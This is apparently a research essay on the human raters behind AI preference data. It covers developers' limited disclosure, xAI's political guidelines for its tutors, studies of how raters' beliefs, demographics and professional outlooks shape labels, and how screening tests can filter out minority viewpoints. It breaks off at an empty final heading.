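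In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) examined public documents on six families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. He asked ten questions about each, including how the company hired, selected and prepared its annotators. The companies were fairly open about the form of the task, such as ranking answers or choosing between two. They disclosed much less about how they selected and trained annotators, or how annotators' backgrounds might affect the data.

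Chalkidis found detailed information on how OpenAI selected contractors only in the InstructGPT paper, and nothing further for GPT-4 or later models. He found general statements for Claude 3 and Claude 4 that Anthropic works with data platforms, which engage and manage the workers. Google wrote that it considers diversity of gender, age, race and ethnicity for "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives" at Gemini, but did not make clear whether these include preference comparisons.

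Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) asked Anthropic about its main sources of human data, and about the instructions, pay and location of the people who produce it. Anthropic answered that the data came from its own teams and several outside vendors, and that further details were proprietary. CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gave the company no points for disclosure on any of these topics. Anthropic did publish standards for the wellbeing of crowd workers. The report gave no credit for the instructions Anthropic published in 2022, because it was unclear whether the company still used them.

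The 2022 demographics are a poor substitute for current ones. They cover only 143 people, whereas roughly 50,000 have used the company's feedback platforms more recently. Its vendors have probably also changed how they recruit as the work has shifted towards experts.

Anthropic's scores come from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which rates developers on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 to 40, although the index also used a new set of indicators that year. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* compares the six companies that the index has covered every year. Among them, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth.

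Even a perfect score would reveal little about who is in the pool. The indicators on human-generated data cover its sources, the instructions, and the workers' pay, location and protections, but not how a company selects its raters, how many it drops, or what they believe.

### Guidelines and selection by outlook

A company can get a particular view into its data by hiring people who hold that view, or by instructing whoever it hires to apply it. Published and leaked documents provide much better evidence of instruction than of hiring by viewpoint.

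Every set of guidelines defines some judgements as correct for raters. OpenAI, for example, told contractors judging the finished InstructGPT to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. They could prefer a more helpful answer if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that another instruction, to reward humility about uncertain facts, had made the model hedge too much. Contractors of any outlook could have produced that result by following the instruction.

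Vendors also write rules. Inc. (2025) reported in July on safety guidelines from Surge AI, which supplies contractors through its subsidiary DataAnnotation.Tech. The guidelines covered medical advice, hate speech, violence and other subjects. Surge told Inc. that the document was several years old and purely for internal research. It was last updated in July 2024, according to Futurism, and Surge took it offline after the magazine's enquiry.

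Another Surge document listed websites that contractors should use or avoid when working on Claude. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* reports that the document was in an open Google Drive folder until Business Insider alerted the company. According to the newsletter Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, Anthropic said it had not known about the list. If that is right, Surge was deciding which sources to trust on Anthropic's behalf without Anthropic's knowledge.

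The clearest reported case of political guidance comes from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which calls its raters "tutors". In February 2025, Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on 'woke'* described a document that new tutors had to review before working on the company's chatbot, Grok. Tutors were asked to look out for "woke ideology", and the document labelled sample answers either as shining examples or as violations of xAI's principles. The correct answer to whether white people can experience racism was "a hard yes". An answer about the effects of racism on marginalized groups counted as a violation.

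Four workers told Business Insider that xAI's training seemed to prioritize right-wing beliefs. One thought the company had designed it to filter out tutors with left-leaning views. Another, who had done similar work elsewhere, called the job "very normal". xAI did not respond to the outlet's questions.

These reports are strong evidence that xAI instructed its tutors on contested political questions, but weak evidence that it selected tutors by their politics. The only person who described a filter was an anonymous worker, who was inferring its purpose. The document could still have changed who did the work, since a left-leaning tutor might have read it and quit. Tutors who stayed and followed it would have produced similar data whatever they believed.

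Seven months later, xAI asked its tutors to take a series of tests on a Thursday, then laid off at least 500 of about 1,500 the next night, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*. The company told staff that it was reducing its number of generalists, and Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025) reported plans for a tenfold increase in specialists. Those laid off would be paid until their contracts ended on 30 November but lost access to xAI's systems immediately, according to Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*.

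xAI said it was choosing people for their knowledge of fields such as medicine and finance, but some of the new jobs also called for a certain taste or temperament. Business Insider found openings for "Memes and Headline Commentary" and for work on Grok's "Personality and Behavior", and reported that the new roles paid $45 to $100 an hour, up from $35 to $65. Hiring people to write jokes for a chatbot requires deciding whose jokes are funny, but the job titles alone do not show whether xAI also considered applicants' politics.

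## How much do identity and belief change the labels people give?

Most research on how raters' identities and beliefs affect their ratings has used ordinary crowdworkers, who rated social media posts for offensiveness or hate. In those studies, raters' beliefs often predict their ratings, while race, gender and age predict them weakly or inconsistently. Newer studies of doctors rating chatbot answers find a lot of disagreement but offer less evidence on which doctors disagree and why.

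### Beliefs about race and speech

The most detailed study of raters' beliefs is *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) by Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues. They recruited 641 Americans on Mechanical Turk. The sample was 13% Black and 85% white, and 29% conservative and 59% liberal. Everyone rated how offensive and how racist the same 15 posts seemed. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people; five were in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans; and five contained swearwords but no slurs. The researchers did not define offensiveness because they wanted people's own reactions. Participants then answered questionnaires about seven attitudes.

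The table shows how political leaning and each attitude correlated with a person's average rating. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. A dash means the correlation was not statistically significant.

| Rater's attitude | Anti-Black posts, rated offensive | Anti-Black posts, rated racist | African American English, rated racist | Swearing, rated offensive |
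|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 | 0.09 | – |
| Hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 0.53 | – | – |
| Offensive speech should be free | −0.39 | −0.47 | – | – |
| Altruism | 0.38 | 0.44 | – | – |
| Empathy | 0.29 | 0.29 | – | – |
| Traditionalism | −0.21 | −0.24 | – | 0.25 |
| Insistence on correct English | −0.15 | −0.17 | – | 0.11 |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.17 |

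People who scored high on racist beliefs found the anti-Black posts much less offensive but the posts in African American English slightly more racist. Conservatives showed a similar pattern and also objected more to swearing. Both groups were stricter about some posts and more lenient about others, so a vendor with too few conservatives could not correct for the shortage by moving every rating up or down.

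Race and gender made less difference. Black raters gave the anti-Black posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white raters gave them 3.59. On the table's scale, that gap is a correlation of about 0.10, and the gap between women and men is about 0.16. Squaring each correlation gives the share of the variation between raters associated with that trait, which is 26% for racist beliefs, 14% for politics, between 2% and 3% for gender, and 1% for race. Black and white raters did not differ significantly on the posts in African American English, although the researchers had expected them to.

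The correlation with racist beliefs exists partly because the questionnaire and the ratings of the posts measure the same opinion. One questionnaire item was the claim that discrimination against racial minorities is no longer a problem in the United States. One of the posts began "Anti-Black racism isn't that big of a deal". Anyone who agrees with the questionnaire item is unlikely to find the post racist.

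Sap and colleagues also ran a study closer to ordinary labelling work, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, six to a post. People with more racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings, and more conservative people again gave posts in African American English higher ratings. But politics no longer predicted ratings of anti-Black posts, and neither race nor gender significantly predicted any ratings. This study had fewer participants and measured each attitude with a single question, so it could easily have missed weak effects.

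### Personality and sexist tweets

In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues asked 109 American crowdworkers to label tweets addressed to authors, journalists and activists. Each worker marked 15 tweets as hate speech or not, then sorted another 15 into five kinds of sexist hate speech or "not hate speech". The researchers labelled the same tweets, with a legal expert deciding the disputed ones, and measured the workers' accuracy as agreement with those labels.

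Left-leaning workers agreed with the expert labels on 70% of tweets in the first task, compared with 63% for right-leaning workers and 58% for centrists. Right-leaning workers also marked more tweets as hate speech, 42% against 29%. People who shared the experts' outlook would tend to agree with their labels whether or not that outlook was right, so neither result shows that left-leaning workers judged better.

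Personality was related to the labels too. More agreeable workers marked fewer tweets as hateful (a correlation of −0.44) and agreed more with the experts (0.46). Workers who scored high on benevolent sexism, the belief that women need men's protection, marked more tweets as hateful (0.48) and agreed less with the experts (−0.47). Hostile sexism had little effect.

Carelessness might explain part of this pattern. Five of the six options in the second task were kinds of hate speech, so a worker who clicked at random would mark 83% of the tweets as hateful and often contradict the experts. Someone who rushed the tweets may have rushed the questionnaires too. Hettiachchi and colleagues excluded nine people who failed attention checks, but such checks catch only the most obvious cases. The strongest correlation was a negative one (−0.61) between accuracy and a score for moral integrity, and it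 is hard to see what difference in values would produce it.

The researchers also interviewed nine other crowdworkers about how they decided on labels. Most put the task's instructions ahead of their own views because they wanted to be paid. One said that the people who set tasks were "not looking for my opinion", and another followed rules on hate speech that she didn't always agree with. A man with years of experience on the site felt freer to take his own position. Detailed guidelines and the threat of losing work should therefore weaken the link between people's beliefs and their labels. Contractors who work for vendors usually face both, while Sap's participants faced neither, since Sap's team had asked for their personal reactions.

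### Raters judging content about their own groups

People may notice insults to their own group that others miss, or know that a word is harmless when outsiders find it shocking. Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* by having three pools of Americans rate 25,500 comments from news sites. One pool was African American, one was LGBTQ, and a control pool was neither. Each pool rated every comment five times. The researchers chose two thirds of the comments for mentioning Black or LGBTQ people.

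The average differences were small. The control pool's odds of calling a comment an identity attack (a hateful remark about someone's identity) were 0.905 times those of the LGBTQ pool. If the LGBTQ pool gave that label 20% of the time, the control pool would give it about 18.5% of the time. The African American pool was more likely than the control pool to see threats and identity attacks, but slightly less likely to see insults. Those two pools did not differ significantly on overall toxicity.

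Larger disagreements on particular comments partly cancelled out in these averages because they went in both directions about equally often. On about 12% of comments, the African American pool's mean toxicity rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale, and the figure for the LGBTQ pool was almost the same. Of the comments with these larger differences, 71% mentioned one of the identities, compared with about half of the comments on which the pools' averages were identical. Chance accounts for some of the 12%, because two groups of five raters from the same pool would sometimes differ by a point.

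Screening may also have narrowed the differences. Applicants had to get at least 75% on a 50-question test, and the vendor chose the highest scorers. Goyal and colleagues kept ambiguous examples about Black and LGBTQ people out of the test so that it would not dictate the answers they wanted to study. A vendor that included such examples could filter out the disagreement it had hired a diverse pool to provide.

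### A result that weakened on reanalysis

In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) had 262 people rate Reddit comments for offensiveness and 506 people rate work emails for politeness, both on five-point scales. The samples matched the American population by sex, age and race. Black raters scored the same comments about 0.29 points more offensive than white raters did. People aged 60 to 64 scored them 0.31 points higher than the youngest group did, while women and men hardly differed.

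People with a college or graduate degree gave politeness scores about 0.14 points lower than people who had only finished high school. This is relevant to contractors because their pools contain so many graduates, but even replacing everyone in a pool without degrees with graduates would lower the average by only that much.

In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) later showed that the offensiveness results were much less certain than they had seemed. Each person had rated about 50 comments. If one 62-year-old is easily offended, she supplies 50 high ratings, and treating them as independent may make her temperament look like a trait of her age group. Maurer and colleagues repeated the analysis with a separate baseline for each person. The estimated differences hardly changed, but the margins of error more than tripled, and no demographic difference remained statistically significant.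 For example, Black raters still scored comments about 0.19 points higher than Asian raters, but the standard error of that estimate rose from 0.045 to 0.160.

A sample of 262 people is too small to settle the question, so the differences may still be real. The reanalysis did not cover the politeness ratings, which have the same structure. If their margins of error grew by the same factor, the gap between college graduates and high-school leavers would still be about 2.6 standard errors from zero, but the gap between Black and Asian raters would fall to 1.7, below the usual threshold for significance.

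### How much demographics explain

Even a real difference between two groups may reveal little about any one member. Inferring an individual's behaviour from a group average is called an ecological fallacy. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) trained a model on labels from 5,002 people to predict which other comments each person would call toxic. They then added components to the model for people who shared a gender, age band, level of education or sexual orientation.

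Orlikowski and colleagues found that adding demographic information about the labellers to their model made no significant difference. On an accuracy measure out of 100, the model scored 68.0 for men without information about gender and 67.7 with it, and 62.2 and 62.3 for women. Assigning people to groups at random worked just as well. But the study did not test race or politics, and the model already had examples of how each person labelled, which a vendor deciding whom to recruit does not have.

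Demographics are more useful when nothing else is known about a person. In *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), which drew on the same collection of comments, a model given only the text predicted individuals' ratings with an average error of 0.88 points. Adding demographics reduced the error to 0.79, and adding survey answers to both reduced it to 0.69.

The share of variation that demographics explain also depends on which items people rate. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variation in labels of sexism, which left 8% for the raters' demographics and everything else. Yet the odds that a Black rater would label a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those of a white rater. If most tweets are plainly sexist or plainly harmless, almost everyone gives them the same label, so demographics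 can explain little of the variation across the whole dataset even when raters differ greatly on the contested tweets.

Maurer and colleagues looked for general patterns in four datasets of harmful-language ratings, with more than 8,000 raters in total. They considered up to 19 rater characteristics, more than 300 text features, and combinations of the two. Their statistical method shrinks weak or uncertain effects towards zero, leaving only the clearest.

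The patterns varied between collections. In Pei and Jurgens's offensiveness ratings and in a separate collection on hate speech, no characteristic of the raters had a clear effect by itself, but age mattered in combination with politics. Older conservatives rated posts as less hateful than younger conservatives did, while among liberals the older raters rated them as more hateful. Comparing all older raters with all younger ones would have largely hidden this difference.

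Maurer and colleagues randomly split the raters in an international toxicity dataset into two similar halves and analysed each separately. In both halves, raters' answers about how important it is to protect vulnerable people predicted their ratings. Only about half of all the clear effects appeared in both halves.

In the largest collection, the best predictors of how toxic a rater found a comment were whether they were happy to see it online and whether they wanted it removed. Those opinions are so close to a toxicity rating that they do little to explain it. The analysis supports looking at attitudes and combinations of traits, but it gives no reason to expect correlations from one project to hold in another.

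### Why a demographically balanced pool can still be skewed

Age, race and gender affect labels through experiences and opinions, which vary a great deal within any group. Suppose that two groups label posts differently only because they differ on one belief. In a simple linear model, the correlation between group and label is then the product of two others:

correlation(group, label) = correlation(group, belief) × correlation(belief, label)

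The figures from Sap and colleagues fit well with the idea that identity affects ratings through beliefs. Being Black rather than white correlated at −0.19 with racist beliefs, which correlated at −0.51 with finding anti-Black posts offensive. The product is 0.10, the same as the observed correlation between race and those ratings. For conservative politics, the same calculation gives 0.70 × −0.51 = −0.36, and the observed figure was −0.37. For gender it gives 0.07, less than the observed 0.16, so gender must also have worked through other attitudes. Women scored higher on empathy, for example. This agreement does not prove that beliefs caused the ratings, especially as participants answered the questions about beliefs afterwards. But it shows how race can be a weak predictor of ratings even when beliefs about race are a strong one.

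Demographic quotas leave much of a skew in place because people also self-select within each group. In an invented example, a profession has 10,000 women, 60% of them cautious, and 10,000 men, 50% of them cautious. The rest are outspoken. As in the earlier example, 2% of cautious people and 1% of outspoken people apply.

| | Cautious applicants | Outspoken applicants | Share cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
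| Women | 120 | 40 | 75% |
| Men | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| All applicants | 220 | 90 | 71% |
| Equal numbers of women and men | – | – | 71% |
| The whole profession | – | – | 55% |

Hiring equal numbers of women and men makes almost no difference, because the pool was already close to balanced by gender. Its excess of cautious people comes from who applied within each gender. With the same preferences as before, this pool would choose the cautious answer 75% of the time, compared with about 68% for the whole profession.

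A pool could meet targets for gender, age, race and ethnicity and still lean heavily towards people who are enthusiastic about AI or averse to risk. Political leaning predicts beliefs about race and speech better than those demographic traits do, so balancing a pool by politics should reduce skew on those subjects more. It might not reduce skew on medical advice, where the attitude that matters could be how much risk a doctor thinks patients should be free to take.

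### Proofs, medical answers and political answers

How much a rater's outlook can matter depends on the task. Values have little effect on checking a mathematical proof, because each step either follows or it doesn't, and one competent checker can show another where the error is. They mainly affect side questions, such as how much a proof should explain. Background can still matter through skill. In a reading test by Pei and Jurgens, people with graduate degrees scored six points higher out of 100 than people who had only finished high school. Qualification tests are meant to detect such differences.

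Medical answers combine facts with judgements about risk. For HealthBench, a test of chatbots' medical answers, 186 physicians made 60,896 decisions about whether an answer met a given criterion. They disagreed on 22.5% of cases. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that consistent differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in these decisions. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and 81.8% remained unexplained.

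The 2.4% means that few physicians were consistently strict or lenient, but it doesn't measure the full influence of their values. A cautious doctor might be stricter than her colleagues about an answer that tells a patient to wait, and more lenient about one that sends the patient to hospital. Her average would look normal, and the effect of her caution would be counted in the unexplained 81.8%, along with her day-to-day inconsistency.

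Some of the disagreement probably came from unclear questions rather than differences in values. The odds that physicians disagreed were about two and a half times as high when the patient's question was ambiguous or left out important context. Cases with genuine medical uncertainty produced no more disagreement than cases without any. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that physicians would disagree less if they had the missing information.

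Doctors disagree more when a case is built around a conflict of values. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) gave 25 physicians 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. One was whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharge them. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the physicians' agreement was 0.24. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option got more than 70% of the votes.

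Chandak and colleagues used each physician's choices to estimate how much weight that physician gave to the patient's autonomy, the patient's benefit, avoiding harm, and fairness. Eleven of the 25 weighted the four values unevenly to a statistically significant degree. The researchers had selected cases that force a trade-off, so ordinary medical questions should produce less disagreement. But in trade-off cases, a pool with unusually many doctors who put autonomy first could easily produce a different majority.

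Psychiatrists have disagreed even more sharply about chatbot answers on mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 answers with a shared rubric. Their reliability scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the minimum of 0.40 that researchers usually want. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Some of the differences were systematic, with gaps of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale.

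In interviews, the psychiatrists attributed their ratings to different clinical philosophies. Jafari and colleagues report that one put safety first, one aimed to keep the person engaged, and one stressed cultural context. This is the closest parallel among experts to the link Sap and colleagues found between beliefs and ratings. Three participants are too few to show how common each philosophy is, but their differences show how much one expert can matter on a small panel. If a vendor replaced one of three psychiatrists with someone who rated answers 1.69 points lower, the average would fall by 0.56 points.

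Training raters together does not remove such differences entirely. For *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of chatbot conversations with teenagers, three clinicians met twice to agree on how to apply the criteria. Their agreement was still only 0.55 on a scale like the one above, because they differed on when a criterion applied.

Raters' outlook has the most room to affect labels on political answers, but there is little direct evidence of this. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), people tried a chatbot designed to help voters compare parties. The odds that a participant saw the chatbot as biased rose 32% with each step to the right on the political scale. Participants judged the chatbot as a whole, whereas contractors rate individual answers, and the participants on the right may have been correct. Still, a vendor whose raters came mostly from the left would have received fewer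 complaints of bias about the same chatbot.

Most of what contractors rate is less divisive than the posts in the older studies. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) compares two collections of toxicity ratings, one by Sap and colleagues, with DICES, a collection in which large groups judged whether chatbot answers were safe. Many items in the toxicity collections split raters into opposing camps, but most items in DICES do not. According to Jafari and colleagues, however, the DICES creators found that demographic factors predicted disagreement about safety.

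The correlations of around 0.5 for anti-Black posts are therefore a poor estimate of how much a lawyer's beliefs affect their grading of a contract memo. The psychiatrists' ratings suggest that beliefs can matter a great deal for experts too, but the relevant beliefs are about how to practise their profession, which a questionnaire about race or free speech would not measure.

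## Do quality filters remove errors or viewpoints?

Quality filters usually remove some errors and some viewpoints. If a vendor drops contractors who disagree with its answer key, it loses both careless people and careful people who see contested items differently. The mix depends on the test questions and on who wrote the key. Vendors rarely publish anything about the people they reject, so most of the evidence comes from academic datasets and a comparison OpenAI made for InstructGPT.

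### What an answer key can detect

A wrong answer to a gold question, like a failed qualification test, doesn't show whether the contractor was careless or disagreed with the answer key. More questions of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of how often the contractor's answers match the key, but they wouldn't show why some answers differ.

An invented example illustrates how a quality filter can remove viewpoints. A vendor's test has 20 questions, and applicants need 17 correct answers to pass. Fifteen questions are clear, such as whether an answer gives the right dose of a drug, and five are contested. Group A makes up 70% of applicants and group B 30%. Both groups get 95% of the clear questions right, so they are equally competent. On the contested questions, group A matches the answer key 90% of the time and group B 40%, because whoever wrote the key thinks like group A.

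The average score is 18.75 in group A and 16.25 in group B. To pass, an applicant can miss at most three questions. If every answer is independent, the chance of passing for someone in group B is

0.463 × 0.663 + 0.366 × 0.317 + 0.135 × 0.087 + 0.031 × 0.010 ≈ 0.44

The first number in each product is the chance of missing exactly zero, one, two or three clear questions. The second is the chance of missing few enough contested questions to stay within the limit. The same sum for group A gives a 0.97 chance of passing. Group B therefore falls from 30% of applicants to 16% of those who pass, and a second test like the first would cut it to 8%.

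| | Group B's share | Accuracy on clear questions | Match with the key on contested questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 30% | 95% | 75% |
| After one test | 16% | 95% | 82% |
| After two tests | 8% | 95% | 86% |

A manager who saw only the last column might conclude that quality was improving, although the remaining contractors are no more accurate than the original applicants. A reward model that exactly fitted the pool's choices on the contested questions would score the key's answer 1.1 above the alternative before the tests and 1.8 above it afterwards.

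The same problem is hard to see in individual scores. Someone in group B who gets 14 clear questions and two contested ones right fails with a score of 16. A careless person in group A who gets 12 clear questions and four contested ones right fails with the same score, despite making three times as many mistakes on the questions that have a right answer.

If the vendor scored only the 15 clear questions, with a pass mark of 13, about 96% of each group would pass and group B would remain 30% of the pool. The vendor would give up little protection against carelessness, since an applicant who got only 70% of all questions right would pass the full test 11% of the time and the shorter one 13% of the time.

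It is hard to know which questions are contested. If the people who write the answer key all think like group A, they will agree with one another and every question will look clear to them. OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT partly measured whether candidates found the same texts sensitive as its researchers did, and it could easily have included both clear and contested questions.

A vendor may also have a good reason to score contested questions. A developer that has decided how its assistant should talk about suicide needs contractors who will apply that policy. If the guidelines state the policy, people in group B can follow it even if they disagree with it, and their 40% should rise. The crowdworkers Hettiachchi and colleagues interviewed mostly put the instructions ahead of their own views. The test is more likely to exclude a viewpoint when the key reflects a preference that nobody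 wrote down.

Having experts write the answer key doesn't solve the problem, because experts can disagree with one another and with everyone else. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (Romberg, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings of 304 online arguments by experts, students new to the task, and crowdworkers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the three experts' agreement about overall quality was 0.44, even though they had developed the rating scheme themselves. The students' agreement was 0.23. When the two groups were combined, agreement was 0.13, lower than in either group alone, so they were applying somewhat different standards. Most of the students would probably do badly on a test based on the experts' ratings, but nobody could tell from their scores whether they lacked skill or valued different things in an argument.

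### Checking people against their own answers

A vendor could instead repeat some questions and check whether each contractor answers them the same way. Someone who clicks at random will often contradict an earlier answer, while someone with a settled minority view should give the same one again. In the invented example, people in group B would pass this check if their opinions were stable.

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for self-contradiction in two datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers out of 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. The researchers drew on an old finding that many people answer poll questions on which they have no opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related.

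Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM in which one person had scored exactly the same answer at least 15 points apart. One participant gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, meaning that the person probably had no real preference. In another 14, they thought the person had formed a judgement on the spot and could reasonably have gone either way. One person gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scores of 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. The researchers attributed four cases to confusion or inattention and one to a real but unsettled opinion.

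This classification depended on the researchers' own reading of each exchange. They also started from cases of inconsistency, so the proportions do not show how often people generally contradict themselves.

PluriHarms compared ratings of similar requests because nobody rated the same request twice. It treated three pairs of requests as equivalent, and 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The average ratings for these two requests were 80 and 65, so the wording affected the group as well as a few erratic people.

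To find out what a filter would do, Ghafouri and colleagues gave each person in PluriHarms an inconsistency score for each theme, such as privacy or self-harm:

inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme ÷ expected variance of the same number of their ratings chosen at random

A score near 0 means that someone rated everything in a theme alike, and a score of 1 means that their ratings varied as much within the theme as across all themes. The researchers split the participants at the median score, and the more consistent half rated requests 13.19 points more harmful on average. The correlation between a person's inconsistency and their average harm rating was −0.65. Because the halves were about the same size, dropping the less consistent one would raise the pool's average by roughly 6.6 points.

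Ghafouri and colleagues also simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five people for each request and calling the request harmful if most of them rated it above 50. They report that removing the more inconsistent people flipped the majority label for 18.6% of requests. Their detailed results list 17 flipped requests when the panels came from the more consistent half and 11 when they came from the less consistent half. If the 18.6% combines both counts, removing the less consistent half flipped about 11%.

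The researchers used data on 97 people to test whether race, gender, age, education, income, politics, religion or several psychological measures predicted inconsistency. None was a statistically significant predictor, although the sample was too small to rule out weak effects.

These results partly support filtering. Scores that swing from 10 to 100 for the same greeting don't measure anyone's values, and removing them would not, on this evidence, mainly remove conservatives, women or older people. But filtering also makes the pool stricter about harm. A company could check its contractors' demographics and politics, find no change after filtering, and still end up with a model that refuses more requests.

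It is hard to say whether the stricter labels are better. The lenient participants may have skimmed and missed what made a request dangerous, or they may have distinguished more carefully between requests, because the inconsistency score does not measure contradictions directly. Suppose five requests about weapons range from a history question to bomb-making instructions. One person rates them 90, 95, 100, 90 and 95, while another rates them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. If each person's ratings have a variance of 1,000 across all themes, the first person's inconsistency is 0.014 and the second's is 0.8.

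The second person is "inconsistent" only because she distinguished between the requests, and she has the lower average. Some of the link between consistency and strictness could therefore come from people who treat a whole topic as dangerous. A filter based on this score would favour them over people who judge case by case. Showing people the same item twice would avoid the problem, because the items would not differ.

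Even a consistency check will miss someone who takes "helpful" to mean comforting when the developer meant informative, because that person will misjudge the same answers in the same way every time. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews and statistical comparisons between groups to find such differences in interpretation. They leave open whether filtering out inconsistent people produces a better reward model.

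### OpenAI's unscreened contractors

The most direct evidence suggests that screening can have little effect on everyday preferences. According to Ouyang and colleagues, a comparison group OpenAI hired without a screening test preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the screened group.

The unscreened contractors also agreed with one another more often, on 77.3% of comparisons versus 72.6% for the screened ones. There is no sign that OpenAI's screening made its pool more uniform, the way filtering does in the invented example.

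The unscreened group may have agreed more often because it relied on simple cues, such as length. OpenAI had looked for people who could handle nuance, and those it chose may have noticed more points in favour of each answer. The two groups may also have judged different material. Whatever the reason, high agreement is poor evidence of careful work, since the unscreened group had more of it.

OpenAI's reward models also predicted the choices of held-out contractors almost as well as those of the contractors they had learned from. But the held-out contractors had passed the screening too, so this result is not evidence about people the screening would have rejected.

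Neither result shows that the contractors shared the values of their professions or of the public. Both groups had signed up with the same vendors, so anyone who disliked the work or had never heard of it was missing from both. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, but this was an easy choice, since people of almost any outlook would prefer an assistant that follows instructions. High agreement within each group also does not mean that the two groups agreed with each other.

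The largest gap is that only about 1% of the prompts used to train the reward model asked for a moral judgement. In the invented example, two rounds of testing would raise agreement between pairs of contractors on contested questions from 63% to 76%. If 1% of prompts were contested, overall agreement would rise by 0.13 percentage points, far less than the margin of error of about 1.5 points on OpenAI's figures. Contractors marked roughly 7% of prompts as sensitive, and even if all of those were contested, the rise would be less than one point. OpenAI's screening could therefore have removed most of the dissenters on moral questions without visibly changing these figures.

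Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that contractors' beliefs and backgrounds might affect value judgements, and that studying prompts on which people disagree would take more work.

### Filters against unusual judgements

Some researchers have tried to exclude people whose judgements are unusual. In *ARBEE*, Luo, Ye and colleagues (2018) paid crowdworkers to label the emotions of characters in film clips, so that computers could learn to read body language. They distinguished "dishonest" workers, who gave useless answers for money, from "exotic" ones, who answered honestly but differently from most people. They acknowledged that the exotic workers' answers could be valuable, for example in studying cultural differences, but limited the number of such workers because they wanted a reasonable degree of consensus.

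Newcomers therefore had to take a short empathy test, and only those who scored above average could do the work. They answered questions about themselves, which could not show whether they would label clips carelessly. A conscientious person who found other people hard to read would fail, and a dishonest one could pass by claiming to be sensitive.

The team's other checks were better suited to catching dishonesty. One flagged contradictions, such as a worker calling a character happy but giving the character's mood a low pleasantness score. Two contradictions in a batch of 20 clips counted as a failure. The researchers also added control clips and accepted a wide range of answers on them, which left plenty of room for honest differences. For an unmistakably sad character, they accepted any pleasantness score up to 6 out of 10.

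Agreement about emotions remained low even after Luo and colleagues set aside the least reliable workers. The average rose only from 0.154 to 0.173, on a scale similar to the one for arguments. Agreement about the characters' gender rose from 0.863 to 0.884, so the workers could evidently follow instructions when the answer was plain. Most of their disagreement about emotions probably came from the clips and from honest differences in perception, which no reasonable filter would have removed.

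A filter can also change who is in a pool without anyone intending it. *FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023) is a set of 32,000 photographs from Meta for testing whether computer vision works equally well for everyone. The researchers hired annotators in the United States, Colombia, Egypt, Kenya, the Philippines and Taiwan for tasks that included judging the skin tone of people in the pictures. They knew that an annotator's own skin tone can affect this judgement, so they collected three opinions on each person. But annotators could start only after their answers to sample tasks matched a fixed answer key closely enough.

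The researchers wanted roughly equal numbers of annotators from each region, but the pass rates differed too much between regions. Some annotators may have had trouble with the instructions, and others may have seen skin tones differently from the people who made the key. The pass rates alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. If annotators failed because they saw skin tones differently, the test would have reduced the diversity that the researchers recruited in six countries to get.

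Selecting people for agreement appears to be more common than selecting them for balance, at least in research on arguments. Romberg and colleagues reviewed 103 datasets and found 18 whose creators had chosen annotators for their consistency with experts. Only five had creators who tried to balance annotators by characteristics such as gender or political ideology. In three datasets, the creators had excluded people for disagreeing with other annotators. Romberg and colleagues criticized this practice for treating diversity as an error and making the group too uniform. It is also riskier than checking people against an answer key written by experts, because it can exclude someone who is right about every item but outnumbered.

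### The case for filtering

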